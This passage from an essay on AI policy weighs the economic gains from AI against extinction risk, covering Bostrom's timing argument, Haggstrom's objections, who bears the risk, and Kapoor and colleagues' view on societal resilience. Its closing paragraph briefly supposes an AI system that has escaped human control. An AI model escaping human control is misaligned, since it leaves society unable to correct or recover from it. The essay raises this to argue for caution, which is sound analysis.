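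The argument's weak point is that the margins are connected. Revenue from current subscriptions helps pay for future models, so heavy use of a harmless tool can still speed the development of a dangerous one. A company barred from releasing better models also has less reason to keep improving the products built on its models. A careful estimate would have to include both effects, though neither makes the whole surplus a cost of regulating future models.

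### The cost of waiting

People who want to move quickly reply that people will also die if AI is delayed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work drew much attention to extinction risks, makes this argument about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

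His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any *x* below 97 per cent. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

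The choice is usually when to launch rather than whether to, and on timing Bostrom is less hasty than a reader might infer from the 97 per cent figure. If safety research lowers the risk over time, a delay can be worth the deaths that occur in the meantime. In most of his scenarios the best delay is a few years at most. A long wait adds little if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting barely reduces it. He expects researchers to learn most once they can study the finished system, so he often favors developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full use.

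Assuming a constant death rate and an average of 40 years of remaining life makes short delays to superintelligence look more deadly than they would be. It implies that one person in 40, or 2.5 per cent, dies each year. In fact about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 per cent of humanity. Even if superintelligence ended all of those deaths at once, a one-year delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points, about a third of the 2.5 points that the assumption implies. The simplification matters less over several decades, because people age and their death rate climbs.

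Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may refuse to pause again when it would help. Development could move to less careful countries or into military programs. Computers would keep improving during the pause, so AI might advance dangerously fast once it ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and some of them, such as work moving abroad, depend on how many countries take part.

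Bostrom's argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives little support to the claim that everyday productivity deserves more weight. It rests on people gaining centuries of additional life, which everyday productivity gains don't provide. It also considers only people alive today. When Bostrom posted the paper on a forum, he stressed that a full judgment would need other factors that he had left out.

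In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects to counting only people alive today, because extinction would also prevent every future life. He also doubts that Bostrom's calculations reflect what living people want. He thinks that most, if asked, would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He cites no survey on this, and people often struggle with questions about small probabilities. But if he is right, maximizing their life expectancy would mean imposing a gamble that they reject.

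### Who gains and who bears the risk

The comparison with surgery also fails on consent. A patient who chooses an operation takes the risk and gets the benefit, but with AI the users get most of the benefit, while extinction would kill people who had never used a chatbot. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

Unequal gains lower the acceptable risk, even without considering consent. Suppose half of the population uses AI and gains 3 per cent, while the other half gains nothing. The highest acceptable risk is still about half a per cent for a user, but it is zero for a non-user. The average across the population is about a quarter of a per cent. Users could in principle compensate non-users, but for a risk of half a per cent they would have to give each non-user an extra 3 per cent of that person's consumption every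 year, which would use up everything the users had gained.

Smaller harms can also fall on people other than those who gain. The owner of a data center earns money from it, while the neighbors may pay more for electricity. An analyst saves two hours on a report that takes her colleagues longer to read. A total such as $183 billion leaves out these losses, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues give as one reason their estimate is not a full analysis of welfare.

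Caution about AI also harms some people. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have the least time to wait and the least to lose, so delay may suit the healthy and comfortable best. Jones finds that people with low consumption should be more willing to accept risk, because additional income is worth more to them. Both arguments depend on the poor sharing in the gains. So far, well-paid and educated people report most of the time savings, and a risk taken on behalf of the poor is hard to justify if others receive the benefits.

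### When institutions set the pace

Jones and Bostrom both write as if society could only raise or lower AI's benefits and dangers together. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think how quickly people and organizations change will determine how soon its effects arrive. The essay, which announced a new research organization, develops a view that two of them had set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI with electricity and the internet.

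Kapoor and colleagues disagree with two groups. The first, which includes many AI executives and even some of the industry's harshest critics, assumes that sufficiently capable AI will overcome every obstacle, so the only way to control its effects is to speed it up or slow it down. The second treats existing professions and rules as fixed and tries to limit how people use AI. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide useful time, but they object to protecting the status quo for its own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

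Their view changes the comparison in medicine, for example. If AI designs drugs faster but trials still take years, a more capable model would bring few cures forward, and a short delay in releasing it would cause fewer deaths than Bostrom's figures imply. Faster and better trials would then save more people than releasing the model sooner, without making AI more dangerous. The software company whose programmers wrote code faster than its reviewers could check it had a similar problem on a small scale.

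They favor using many defenses against the risks at once and consider society's resilience the most neglected of these. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely only on making each model safe or keeping it out of the wrong hands. This is persuasive for fraud and hacking, which come as many separate attacks, so people can repair the damage and learn from it. It is much harder to see how a society would recover from an AI system that had already escaped human control. Someone who thinks that outcome likely will still want to slow the development of the models.
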